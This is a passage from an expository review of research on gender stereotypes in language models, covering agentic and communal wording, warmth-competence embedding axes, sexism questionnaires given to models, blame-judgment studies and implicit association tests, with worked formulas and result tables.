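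Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026), in *Contaminated Collaboration*, also found almost no gender difference in agentic language. They had Llama 3.3 write 800 career plans from matched biographies. On average, 61.0% of sentences were agentic in plans for men and 59.1% in plans for women, a difference that chance could explain. However, their prompt told the model to suggest careers without invoking gender stereotypes, so the result may not hold without that instruction.

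In the largest of these comparisons by number of models, *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for persuasive messages, such as a request to a "female coworker" or a "male coworker" to swap lunch shifts. GPT-4o compared the two messages in each pair on 19 features of style, twice, with the order swapped. Across the models, messages to women tended to be more communal, affectionate and polite, and messages to men more agentic and direct. GPT-5's messages differed more by the recipient's gender than those of the older GPT-4.1, so newer models are not always less stereotyped.

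The kind of text probably explains some of the disagreement. A résumé mostly lists jobs and qualifications, while a persuasive message leaves the tone entirely to the model. The prompts also differ. Someone who mentions that a coworker is female may seem to be asking for a message tailored to a woman. In that case, the user did want a tailored message, and the model's mistake is about what women like to read.

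### Placing names on a warmth axis

A second method looks inside the model. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and words with related meanings have similar lists. A researcher averages the embeddings of words for high warmth, does the same for low warmth, and subtracts the second average from the first. The result, **a**, is a direction that runs from cold to warm. A name with the embedding **x** then gets the score

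$$d = \frac{\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{a}}{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{a}}$$

For example, suppose a model used only two numbers per word. If warm words average (3, 1) and cold words average (1, 1), the axis is their difference, (2, 0). A name at (2.5, 4) scores (2.5 × 2 + 4 × 0)/(2² + 0²) = 1.25, and a name at (1.5, 4) scores 0.75, so the first name is closer to the warm end. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, and with several axes, the calculation also accounts for overlap between them.

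Fraser, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2021), in *Understanding and Countering Stereotypes*, applied this to an older kind of embedding, in which a word has the same numbers in every sentence. They first tested the axes on 3,159 dictionary words not used to build them. The best embeddings put 85% of the warmth words and 86% of the competence words on the correct side. They then placed 24 groups, such as nurses and grandfathers, on the axes, using words that crowdworkers had given as stereotypes of each group. Two thirds of the groups fell in the quadrant expected from earlier surveys.

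In current models, a word's embedding depends on the sentence around it. Schuster and colleagues therefore placed 100 common female names and 100 common male names in neutral sentences such as "This is Mary", and averaged the resulting embeddings. In all 12 of their models, which ranged from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 3.2, female names were on average closer to the warm end. Male names were closer to the competent end in 10 models. Of the other two, one showed no statistically significant difference, and in GPT-Neo female names were closer to the competent end.

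The evidence was weaker for words such as "mother" and "uncle", perhaps because there were only nine per gender. The scores are also relative, so a lower score for James than for Mary does not mean that the model represents James as cold. An association inside a model does not necessarily appear in its output, as Bommasani and Liang's two results for GPT-2 show.

### Asking for traits and sorting the answers

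With dictionaries and axes, researchers can measure only the traits they chose in advance. Alternatively, they can have the model generate the traits and sort them afterwards. Nicolas and Caliskan asked three models (ChatGPT 3.5, Llama 3 and Mixtral 8x7B) for 50 single-word characteristics that most Americans would think describe a group. They covered 87 groups, including women, men, nurses and atheists, with 1,366 different terms.

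Earlier research found that about 14 dimensions account for 80–95% of the stereotypes people write when they can answer freely. Four of the dimensions are parts of warmth (sociability and morality) and competence (ability and assertiveness). The others include status, beliefs, appearance, emotion and health. Nicolas and Caliskan found that dictionaries for all these dimensions covered 88–94% of the models' answers, while those for warmth and competence alone covered 54–63%.

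A dimension's prevalence is how often it comes up, and its direction is how far the answers lean toward the high or low end. Suppose a model gives 50 traits for women, of which 15 concern sociability, 12 of them high and 3 low. Sociability then has a prevalence of 30% and a direction of (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6. If 5 of the 50 traits for men concern sociability, 4 high and 1 low, its direction is also 0.6, but its prevalence is 10%. The model portrays women and men as equally sociable, but sociability is a much bigger part of how it describes women.

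ChatGPT's answers about women and men differed mainly in how often they mentioned certain traits. Sociability came up more often for women and assertiveness more often for men, although the direction was similar. People show the same pattern with occupations. Americans rate nurses and doctors as similarly warm and competent, but when they describe them freely, they talk mostly about nurses' warmth and doctors' competence, a difference that a questionnaire with rating scales would not detect.

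The prompt asked what most Americans think, a wording psychologists often use to stop people from hiding unpopular opinions. This wording measures whether a model can report a stereotype, which a person or model can do without applying it to anyone. Nicolas and Caliskan suspect that models do not distinguish sharply between reporting a stereotype and applying it, but say that this needs more research.

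In *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes*, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) asked for descriptions of individuals instead. They wrote 24 profiles of Italian graduates under 35, half women and half men, with matching fields and levels of experience. Acting as a career adviser, GPT-5 suggested a job, an industry and three adjectives for each profile. The researchers repeated this three times and sorted the answers into categories by hand.

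The adjectives differed significantly by gender (*p* = 0.002), but the jobs and industries did not (*p* = 0.27 and 0.38). Of the 108 adjectives given to each gender, 27 for women and 11 for men were relational or emotional, such as "empathetic", while 13 for women and 25 for men were about leadership and influence. The odds of a relational or emotional word were about 2.9 times higher for a woman.

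The contrast between jobs and adjectives is less certain than it looks. GPT-5 suggested human resources roles to five women and one man, and a study with only 72 job suggestions could easily miss a real difference. The *p* value for the adjectives is also probably too low, because the test treats all 216 as independent, but they came in threes from repeated runs of the same 24 profiles. Still, the difference in adjectives is large and in the predicted direction, and it shows that a study of job suggestions alone can miss stereotyping in the same answers.

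### Agentic and communal job postings

Stereotyped wording can also be part of a model's input. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, wrote 20 job postings in agentic language ("competitive", "decisive") and 20 in communal language ("collaborative", "supportive"). Six small open models played a recruiter and rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend each job to a candidate. The prompt described the candidate only by gender and an interest in new opportunities.

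| Candidate | Agentic postings | Communal postings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 6.72 | 7.53 | 0.8 |
| Man | 6.85 | 7.11 | 0.3 |

The difference was statistically significant for women but not for men. Communal postings also had different job titles, such as Patient Care Coordinator rather than Senior Sales Strategist, so Kitahara and Yamaguchi repeated the test with the title or the description removed. The descriptions alone produced most of the effect for women, and the titles alone produced no significant effect. When the models played a job seeker instead, women's interest in the two kinds of posting was almost the same (8.35 and 8.47).

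Women scored 0.13 points below men for agentic postings and 0.42 points above them for communal ones. Averaged over all the postings, women scored slightly higher. Kitahara and Yamaguchi conclude that agentic language penalises women, but the scores are at least as consistent with the models steering women towards communal jobs more than holding them back from agentic ones. This could still matter, because social role theory expects such steering to maintain a division of labour. The profiles gave no information except gender, so the effect may be smaller with a full CV.

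### Whether two dimensions are enough

The best argument for using only warmth and competence is that they work across groups. Omrani, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Social-Group-Agnostic Word Embedding Debiasing via the Stereotype Content Model*, tried to remove bias from older embeddings using words for these two dimensions instead of words for gender. To measure the bias, they ranked professions by closeness to male words and again by closeness to female words, and correlated the rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings were identical. Their method raised it from 0.83 to 0.97, while removing gender directly gave 0.99. Results were similar for race and age.

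This suggests that much of the bias overlaps with warmth and competence, but the large improvement appeared with only one of the three removal methods tried on these dimensions. Schuster and colleagues make a more practical argument for using two dimensions. They found gender differences most clearly with two, partly because more dictionary words define each axis, which makes it more stable. Testing 14 dimensions at the 5% level also gives about a 51% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent.

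Measuring only warmth and competence can miss part of a stereotype. In the letters that Wan and colleagues collected, "beauty" was among the nouns most typical of women for both models, but appearance is neither warmth nor competence. A competence score that combines ability with assertiveness can also hide a difference if a model describes women as equally able but less assertive than men. Nicolas and Caliskan found that adding the full set of dimensions to a positive-or-negative score improved predictions of how favourably a model rated a group overall. For ChatGPT, the share of variation explained rose from 24% to 53%.

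Two dimensions are probably enough to detect that gender changes a description. Researchers need the narrower dimensions to learn how the description changes, and preferably they would predict the result for each one before looking at the results.

### Whether a difference in wording is a harm

Schuster and colleagues regard unequal associations as a representational harm, meaning that portraying groups unequally is wrong even if it has no further consequences. According to Fraser and colleagues, stereotypes can deny people equal standing, affect who gets jobs and other resources, and cause distress or underachievement in people who come to believe them. Even a flattering stereotype can pressure people to fill a role they do not want.

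Calling Kelly kind in a letter may harm her chances even if she is kind, because space is limited and a sentence about her kindness takes the place of one about her research. This is the strongest reply to the objection that the description wrongs nobody. Wan and colleagues cite studies of human-written letters in which readers considered people described in agentic terms more hireable, which fits the hiring experiment by Bohren and colleagues. But the effect depends on the job, and "kind" may help Kelly more than "brilliant" would if she applies to work in a nursery.

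An assistant's wording can also spread to what its users write. Hossain and colleagues had 123 students write career plans about a woman or a man with the same biography. Students who worked without AI used agentic sentences 11.7 percentage points more often for men than for women. The gap was 3.2 points among students who used a neutral version of Llama 3.3, and 24.2 points among those who used a version secretly instructed to follow gender stereotypes. Each group had only about 20 essays, so the difference between the first two gaps could easily be chance, but the third gap is much larger. The experiment shows that an assistant instructed to be biased can change how its users describe women, but not that ordinary assistants do this.

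The size of the difference also matters. When Llama 3.3 wrote the career plans alone with the neutral prompt, the gap was 1.9 points, or about one sentence in fifty. Few readers would notice that in a single plan, and it seems unlikely to affect whether anyone gets or keeps a job.

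## Measuring sexist attitudes and favourable treatment of women

A letter can describe Kelly in stereotyped words without showing a low opinion of her. The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, a well-established questionnaire for measuring opinions of women, also covers attitudes that seem to favour them.

### Hostile and benevolent sexism

In *The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory* (1996), Peter Glick and Susan Fiske argued that sexism involves more than dislike of women. Hostile sexism is an openly negative view of women. Benevolent sexism seems positive, at least to the person who holds it, but casts women as weak or dependent. Either attitude could lead a manager to keep a woman off a demanding project, whether because he thinks women complain too much or because he wants to spare her the stress.

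The theory traces both kinds of sexism to men's power over women, to beliefs about how the sexes differ, and to heterosexual relationships. Each has a hostile and a benevolent form:

| Source | Hostile form | Benevolent form |
|---|---|---|
| Paternalism | Women are incompetent and need men to control them | Men should protect and provide for women |
| Gender differentiation | Men are more competent in high-status fields | Women are purer and more moral than men |
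| Heterosexuality | Women use sex to manipulate men | A man is incomplete without a woman's love |

People who score high on hostile sexism tend to score high on benevolent sexism too, although the first is negative about women and the second positive. *Hostile and benevolent sexism* (Glick and Fiske, 1997) argues that the two go together because both justify traditional gender roles. Benevolent sexism offers affection and protection to women who keep to those roles, while hostile sexism is directed at women who seem to compete with men for power.

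The theory has a built-in limit. It assumes that women and men are the only genders and that everyone is heterosexual.

### How the inventory works

The inventory has 22 statements, half of them hostile ("Women are too easily offended") and half benevolent ("Women should be cherished and protected by men"). Respondents answer from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For six of the statements, such as "Men are complete without women", it is disagreement that counts as sexist, so researchers subtract those answers from 5. They then average all 22 answers, or the 11 on each subscale, as UC San Diego's scoring guide explains:

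$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{22}\left(\sum_{i \in D} a_i + \sum_{i \in R} (5 - a_i)\right)$$

where *a<sub>i</sub>* is the answer to statement *i*, *D* is the set of 16 ordinary statements and *R* the set of six reversed ones.

The reversed statements help catch people who give the same answer to everything. Someone who strongly disagreed with all 22 statements would score (16 × 0 + 6 × 5)/22 = 1.36, not 0. A language model that rejected every generalisation about women and men would therefore appear slightly sexist.

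Studies of people have linked higher sexism scores to worse evaluations of female job applicants and fewer recommendations of women for management. Stańczak cites research in which benevolent sexism impaired women's performance on cognitive tasks more than hostile sexism did.

### Giving the inventory to language models

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave the inventory to 17 models, mostly versions of Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemini. They also gave the models an eight-item scale of racism towards Black people and a 30-item questionnaire on moral values. They treated each model as a single respondent and gave it one item at a time, in five separate runs.

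They first tested reliability, which is how far a measure gives the same result when irrelevant details change. They reworded the statements, reversed the order of the answer options, or ended the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon. They then calculated the share of answers that stayed the same. The results for the sexism inventory were:

| Change | Least consistent model | Most consistent model |
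|---|---|---|
| Reworded statements | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| Reversed answer options | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Different punctuation | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The models' answers changed a lot when the wording changed, but people's answers also change with wording. All 17 models were within the normal range for a comparison group of 144 Americans.

Reversing the options should barely change a model's answers, since the meaning stays the same. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer only 19% of the time, close to the roughly 17% expected from picking at random among six options. Its score is therefore almost useless as a measure of sexism. The six models with a consistency below 0.6 were all small, with at most 12 billion parameters. The other 11 had a consistency of at least 0.71.

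Jung and colleagues next checked whether the scores were related to each other as they are in people. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47). Models with higher benevolent sexism scores also tended to score higher on valuing authority (0.43), and those with higher hostile sexism scores tended to score lower on valuing fairness (−0.37). All three correlations were in the direction theory predicts.

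This is weaker support than it seems, because with only 17 models, none of the three correlations is statistically significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. Several of the models are also closely related. The correlations could also arise simply because some developers train their models more thoroughly than others to reject prejudiced statements. Those models would score low on both sexism and racism, regardless of their other behaviour.

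### Sexism scores and reference letters

The most important test was of ecological validity, or how far test scores agree with behaviour in realistic tasks. Using Wan and colleagues' method, Jung and colleagues had 16 of the models write reference letters for Kelly and Joseph. They left out Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, because it did not follow the instructions well enough. They counted words in three stereotypically male categories, such as words for ability, and two stereotypically female categories, such as communal words. For each category they calculated an odds ratio that was above 1 if the letters fitted the stereotype, then averaged the five ratios.

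All 16 models scored above 1, from 1.42 to 1.75. But models with higher sexism scores on the inventory tended to write less stereotyped letters. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score and wrote the most stereotyped letters, including one that praised a woman's "warm and generous spirit". Similarly, models with lower scores on the racism scale tended to show a larger gap between the neighbourhoods they recommended to white and to Black users. Models' scores on moral values were at best weakly related to their advice about dilemmas.

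The ranking of models by their letters is uncertain, because 11 of the 16 scored between 1.56 and 1.69 and a typical model's score varied by almost 0.1 between runs. The list of communal words includes "him" and "her" but not "his", so "her work" adds to the count and "his work" does not. Letters about women therefore look more communal than otherwise identical letters about men. The size of this error depends on how often a model uses pronouns, so it could affect the ranking too.

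For these reasons, it would be rash to conclude that a low sexism score predicts more stereotyped letters, but the study does show that a low score is not evidence of fair letters.

### Why the scores and the letters disagree

Jung and colleagues suggest that direct questions trigger safeguards that a request for a letter does not. During post-training, developers teach models to avoid prejudiced statements, and "Women are too easily offended" is easy to recognise as one. A letter that calls Kelly warm contains nothing a developer would obviously want to penalise. Post-training could therefore change a model's answers to the questionnaire without changing its letters much.

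This is plausible, and it fits Yahia and colleagues' finding that models' preference for stereotyped sentences stayed about the same through post-training. A direct test would be to give the same model the questionnaire and the letter task before and after post-training. Jung and colleagues' data cannot settle this, because every model in their letter task had already been post-trained.

*A Future Only "Generated" for Some* (Fang, 2025), an undergraduate research report, describes a similar gap. Most models rejected sexist statements on a 66-item questionnaire that included the inventory, but 57% of 750 stories from five models contained the stereotype that the prompt targeted. This is weak evidence, because the prompts were based on stereotypes that had appeared in earlier stories.

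The answer format may also matter. Few users ask a chatbot to rate its agreement from 0 to 5, and models can respond differently when they have to choose a number than when they write freely.

The two tasks may also measure different things, since the inventory is about prejudice and the letters are about stereotypes. The human studies linked sexism scores to evaluations of job applicants, so a closer equivalent would be to ask each model whether it would hire Kelly.

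### The "women are wonderful" effect

The inventory's benevolent subscale measures only one kind of positive attitude towards women. In the 1990s, Eagly and fellow psychologist Antonio Mladinic described a broader pattern, now called the "women are wonderful" effect, in which people tend to evaluate women more favourably than men, especially on social and moral qualities. This effect can exist alongside discrimination against women, because being seen as likeable rarely gives someone power.

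*Evaluating Gender Bias of LLMs in Making Morality Judgements* (2024) provided early evidence of similar favourable treatment of women by language models, using matched pairs of stories. When a model reached different verdicts on the two versions of a story, it usually judged the woman more favourably. This happened in 85% of such cases for GPT-4-turbo and 63% for Claude 3 Opus.

*Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution* (Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2026) also varied the gender of the other person in the story. The study used 11,270 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o rewrote each post in four versions, one for each pairing of a male or female narrator with a man or woman on the other side of the conflict. Four models then decided whether the narrator was at fault.

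In one post, a man refuses to move near his partner's university because the degree seems unlikely to justify the extra rent and debt. All four models found him not at fault when the partner was a boyfriend, but three blamed him when the partner was a girlfriend.

| Model | Paired verdicts that changed | Man blamed, other party a man | Man blamed, other party a woman | Odds ratio, narrator a woman | Odds ratio, other party a woman |
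|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 6.3% | 3% | 6% | 0.74 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 10.7% | 14% | 23% | 0.65 | 9.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.2% | 7% | 11% | 0.48 | 8.1 |
| Qwen 32B | 19.1% | 20% | 30% | 0.91 | 2.7 |

Making the narrator a woman lowered the odds that the models blamed the narrator by 9–52%, while making the other party a woman multiplied those odds by 2.7–9.2. The models were somewhat more lenient towards women and much harsher towards people in conflict with women.

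The odds ratios are large because they come from a regression that compares versions of the same post. For GPT-5 mini, making the other party a woman raised the share of male narrators it blamed from 14% to 23%. That is an odds ratio of only about 1.8, compared with 9.2 in the regression. Most posts get the same verdict in every version because the narrator is clearly right or clearly wrong, so the effect on the remaining borderline posts has to be large to move the overall share by 9 points.

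The share of verdicts that changed is also hard to interpret, because models sometimes change their verdict on identical text. In repeated runs of GPT-5 mini, 7–10% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that text. Two runs on the same text would therefore disagree at least 10% of the time, about as often as verdicts changed when the gender was changed. The evidence for bias is the direction of the changes. Random changes should favour women and men equally, but 64–73% of the changes favoured women. Subtracting the changes that favoured men from those that favoured women leaves a net effect of 1.7–5.2% of all comparisons.

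Changing one person's gender in a romantic conflict also turns a same-sex couple into a different-sex one, or the reverse. Sharma and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on 6,855 posts that were not about romance. The odds of blame were still 2.1 to 4.2 times higher when the other party was female. The smaller effect of the narrator's gender remained significant in three of the four models.

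No human judges saw the rewritten posts, so the study does not establish whether models favour women more than people do. The models are still biased by the standard of equal treatment, because the conduct is the same in all four posts of each set.

### Benevolent sexism, favouritism or caution

If the effect is benevolent sexism, models should favour women because they see them as weak or in need of protection. Sharma and colleagues asked the models to rate the other party on seven qualities from 1 to 10. Female parties scored 0.3 to 0.6 points higher on vulnerability and need for protection, and about 0.2 points lower on control over the situation. These differences fit benevolent sexism, but women also scored higher on reasonableness and lower on responsibility for the conflict, which have little to do with weakness. Changed verdicts were also more consistently related to changes in perceived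 harm, sympathy and reasonableness than to changes in vulnerability or need for protection.

Simple favouritism, a higher opinion of women in general, explains the ratings for reasonableness, but not why the other party's gender matters so much more than the narrator's. GPT-5 mini could have blamed female narrators much less often than male ones, but when the other party was a woman, it blamed 21% of female narrators and 23% of male narrators. The other party's gender may matter more because narrators have a whole post to explain themselves, while the model has to guess the other party's side and may rely on stereotypes to do so.

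A model might also be reacting to the idea of a man mistreating a woman. If so, the other party's gender should matter less when the narrator is a woman than when the narrator is a man. Sharma and colleagues found no significant difference of this kind in any of the four models.

Post-training may have made some models especially cautious about violence against women. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, asked ten models whether it was acceptable to abuse or torture a woman or a man to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. They reasoned that general protectiveness towards women should affect answers about both acts, while sensitivity to the topic of gender-based violence should mainly affect answers about abuse, because people associate abuse with that topic more closely than they do torture.

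Six of the ten models rated abusing a man as more acceptable than abusing a woman. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average gap was 2.13 points for abuse and 0.78 for torture, but the pattern varied greatly between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated torturing a woman, torturing a man and abusing a man at 7, but averaged 1.48 for abusing a woman, which looks like sensitivity to that topic. GPT-5.5 had gaps of more than 4 points for both acts, which looks more like general protectiveness towards women. Llama 4 Scout and Microsoft Copilot always strongly disagreed, and DeepSeek V4-Flash always strongly agreed.

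These answers could also reflect attitudes in the training text. Bolzoni and Capraro cite experiments in which people were more willing to sacrifice a man than a woman.

A result from another task suggests that the favouritism may not be specific to women. Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026), in *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, had nine models judge whether sentences such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard" were fair. They varied the grammatical person and gender in each sentence. Models consistently favoured non-binary people and disfavoured men. Ambivalent sexism theory does not cover non-binary people, so it cannot explain why models favour them. A general tendency to favour groups that often face discrimination could explain it, and post-training is a likely source of that tendency.

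The results probably have more than one cause, and the causes may differ between models. Benevolent sexism remains unproven, mainly because these studies did not test for its costs to women. Several experiments could separate the explanations:

- **Change the woman's role.** If a model favours a woman less when she works long hours while her husband raises the children, that points to benevolent sexism. Simple favouritism would make no difference between the roles.
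- **Offer her responsibility.** A model with a benevolent bias would take a woman's side in a conflict but hesitate to give her a difficult assignment. A model that simply favoured women would do both.
- **Test attitudes towards men.** Glick and Fiske, in *The ambivalence toward men inventory* (1999), measure hostile and benevolent attitudes towards men, which are strongly related to sexism towards women in people. Scenarios based on that inventory could show whether models blame men because they assume men are powerful and can look after themselves.
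- **Compare training stages.** An effect that is absent from the base model but present after post-training is unlikely to have come directly from attitudes in the original text.

### Using sexism scales to label text

Researchers can use the content of a sexism scale without asking a model to fill it in. In *Call me sexist, but*, Samory, Sen and colleagues (2020) collected 764 statements from many scales, including the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, and used the main scales to write instructions for labelling tweets. The instructions cover four kinds of sexist content: rules for how women or men should behave, stereotypes and comparisons, endorsements of inequality, and denials that inequality exists. Because scales measure attitudes and do not cover insults, Samory and colleagues added separate labels for sexist phrasing.

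Under these instructions, crowdworkers judged only 278 of 678 tweets from a dataset of hostile sexism to be sexist, and 183 of 678 from a dataset of benevolent sexism. A widely used program for detecting toxic language performed worst of the methods tested on tweets, because it often missed politely worded sexism. People can also miss this kind of sexism. Crowdworkers disagreed with the scales about only 21 of the 764 statements, but most of those expressed benevolent sexism or sexism against men.

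*Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (2026) applies the inventory's categories to parliamentary speeches. Under its instructions, a speech counts as hostile or benevolent sexism only if it fits at least one of the three corresponding forms, such as protective paternalism. The same instructions would work on text from a language model, with no need to assume that the model has attitudes.

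The concept of ambivalent sexism applies to language models better than the questionnaire does. Researchers can use its categories to label text, and can use the concept to predict which women a model will favour and when. The questionnaire shows how a model responds to blunt statements about women, which is useful to know if users ask about such statements. So far, there is no good evidence that it measures an attitude that affects how the model performs other tasks.

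Labelling also misses some bias. When a model blames a man for refusing to support his girlfriend's studies, the verdict contains no sexist statement and may even be reasonable. The bias appears only when the model excuses him for treating a boyfriend the same way, so detecting it requires a matched pair of cases that differ only in the partner's gender.

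## Measuring associations between gender and other ideas

A model that rejects every sexist statement on a questionnaire can still write stereotyped letters. Psychologists faced a similar problem with people, who may hide a prejudice or not know they have one, so they developed indirect tests. In these tests, researchers infer what a person associates with women and men from how well the person performs another task, without asking for an opinion.

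### The implicit association test

Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz introduced the best-known indirect test, the implicit association test (IAT), in 1998. Participants see one word at a time and sort it into a category as fast as they can by pressing one of two keys. The version about gender and careers has four categories: men, women, career and family. In one round, participants press the left key for men's names and career words, and the right key for women's names and family words. In another round, career and family switch keys, so "Ben" shares a key with "wedding" and "Julia" with "office". Most people are faster when men's names share a key with career words. Researchers take the difference in speed as a sign that these people associate men with careers and women with families.

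The score, *D*, is the difference between the average response times in the two rounds, divided by the standard deviation *s* of the participant's times:

$$D = \frac{\bar{t}_{\text{reversed}} - \bar{t}_{\text{stereotyped}}}{s}$$

Someone who averages 750 milliseconds in the stereotyped round and 850 in the reversed one, with a standard deviation of 250, has a *D* of 0.4. Every word has a correct key in both rounds. For example, "office" is a career word whichever name shares its key. The test therefore measures how much an unfamiliar pairing slows people down rather than which pairing they would choose.

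Critics dispute both the stability of the IAT and its power to predict behaviour. When the same people take the test twice, their two scores typically correlate at only about 0.5, which is high enough for comparing large groups but too low to diagnose bias in an individual. A 2009 review by Greenwald and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.27 between IAT scores and how people judge or treat others. A 2013 review led by Frederick Oswald, one of the critics, put it at about 0.15 for race and ethnicity. These correlations imply that the test explains about 7% and 2% of the variation in behaviour, respectively. In 2019, Benedek Kurdi and colleagues concluded that results varied so much between studies that it was more useful to ask when the test predicts behaviour than whether it does.

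Psychologists also disagree about what the score means. Apsel and Jones (2026) write in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* that researchers traditionally read it as a person's hidden attitude. In a newer view, it reflects associations that people pick up automatically from ideas that often occur together around them, whatever they believe. If so, the test should be easier to adapt to language models, which also learn from words that occur together.

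### From response times to word embeddings

In 2017, Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan introduced the word-embedding association test (WEAT), which measures the similarity between embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a program represents words. It uses similarity instead of response time because embeddings have no response time. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025) explains that the test relies on the principle that people react faster to words that are close in meaning. Such words also have similar embeddings.

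The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The test first calculates how much closer each gendered word *w* is to a set of home words, *A*, than to a set of work words, *B*:

$$s(w) = \operatorname*{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) - \operatorname*{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w, b)$$

It then compares the female words, *X*, with the male words, *Y*, and divides by the standard deviation of *s* across all of them:

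$$d = \frac{\operatorname*{mean}_{x \in X} s(x) - \operatorname*{mean}_{y \in Y} s(y)}{\operatorname*{SD}_{w \in X \cup Y} s(w)}$$

For example, take two words per gender, with invented similarities:

| Word | Average similarity to home words | Average similarity to work words | Difference, *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| she | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| her | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| he | 0.32 | 0.34 | −0.02 |
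| him | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.02 |

The female words average 0.08 and the male words 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.045. The effect size is 0.08/0.045, or about 1.8, close to the maximum of 2. It would be the same if every difference were a tenth as large, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. A large effect size therefore means that the embeddings consistently separate female from male words, but the gap between their averages may be tiny.

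The score is also relative, like the IAT's. In the example, the male words are equally close to home and work, so the whole effect comes from the female words. Researchers can check for this by testing home words and work words separately.

To test whether an effect could be due to chance, researchers repeatedly shuffle the words between the two genders and count how often the effect is at least as large. There are only six ways to divide four words into two pairs, and two of them give an effect of 1.8 in one direction or the other, so this result could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.33). Real tests use longer lists for this reason.

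Charlesworth, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language*, applied the test to more than 65 million words of English from seven sources, including parents talking to small children, novels and television scripts. They trained separate embeddings on each source and combined the results:

| Association | Combined effect size |
|---|---|
| Women with home, men with work | 0.76 |
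| Women with reading, men with maths | 0.55 |
| Women with good, men with bad | 0.53 |
| Women with arts, men with science | 0.44 |

The association of women with good things is another form of the "women are wonderful" effect. Of the 28 results (four associations in seven sources), 24 were in the expected direction, but fewer than a third were statistically significant. In parents' speech to children, the link between women and home was slightly reversed (−0.13), although chance could explain that. The combined results are good evidence that English text contains these associations, but much weaker evidence about any single source.

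Charlesworth and colleagues used embeddings to study the texts and the society that produced them. Testing a chatbot with embeddings is harder. Later versions of the test put each word in a bland sentence first, as Schuster and colleagues did with names. But researchers turned to prompts because many companies keep their models' embeddings private, and because earlier research found little relation between bias in embeddings and bias in what a system does.

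### Pairing words with Julia and Ben

For *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) wrote a test that needs nothing except a model's answers. The prompt lists words such as "wedding" and "office" in random order and tells the model to write either "Julia" or "Ben" after each. The score is

$$\text{bias} = \frac{N(J,F)}{N(J,F)+N(J,C)} + \frac{N(B,C)}{N(B,F)+N(B,C)} - 1$$

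where *N*(*J*,*F*) is the number of family words that the model gives to Julia, *C* stands for career words and *B* for Ben. A score of 1 means that Julia gets all the family words and Ben all the career words, 0 means no pattern, and −1 means the reverse of the stereotype.

In a typical answer to the science version, GPT-4 paired "girl" with seven school subjects, five of them in the arts and humanities, and "boy" with the other seven, five of them in science and maths. This answer's score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

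When one name gets more words than the other, the score depends on what the counts are divided by. Suppose Julia gets three of seven family words and one of seven career words, and Ben gets the rest. The formula divides by the number of words each name gets, which gives 3/4 + 6/10 − 1 = 0.35. But in their own numerical example, Bai and colleagues divide by the number of words in each category, which gives 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29. Apsel and Jones also divide this way. The two methods agree when each name gets half the words.

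The study covered eight models and 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. These are the main gender scores from the large round of tests in spring 2024:

| Model | Women with family, men with career | Women with humanities, men with science | Women with weakness, men with power |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
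| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.26 |

Bai and colleagues write that all eight models reproduced the stereotype about science. All eight scores are above zero, but the confidence intervals for Alpaca and the two smaller Llama models include zero. These three models may also be more biased than their low scores suggest, because a small model that can only partly do the task and answers almost at random will score close to zero.

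The strongest associations involved traits other than gender. The average score was 0.42 for age, 0.63 for disability and 0.71 for a test that paired "black" and "white" with unpleasant and pleasant words. But for typically Black and white names, the average was about zero (−0.03). The high score for "black" and "white" may partly reflect negative meanings of "black" and "dark" that have nothing to do with race. This is less of a problem for the career test, since "Julia" and "Ben" have few other meanings.

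The wording of the prompt greatly affected some models' scores. In their supplementary results, Bai and colleagues report career scores of 0.04, 0.38 and 0.65 for Llama 2 70B under three wordings of the same task. Claude 3 Opus scored between 0.88 and 1.00 under all three. A researcher who used only one prompt could have concluded that Llama 2 70B had no bias about careers or a strong one, depending on the wording.

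### From word pairs to decisions

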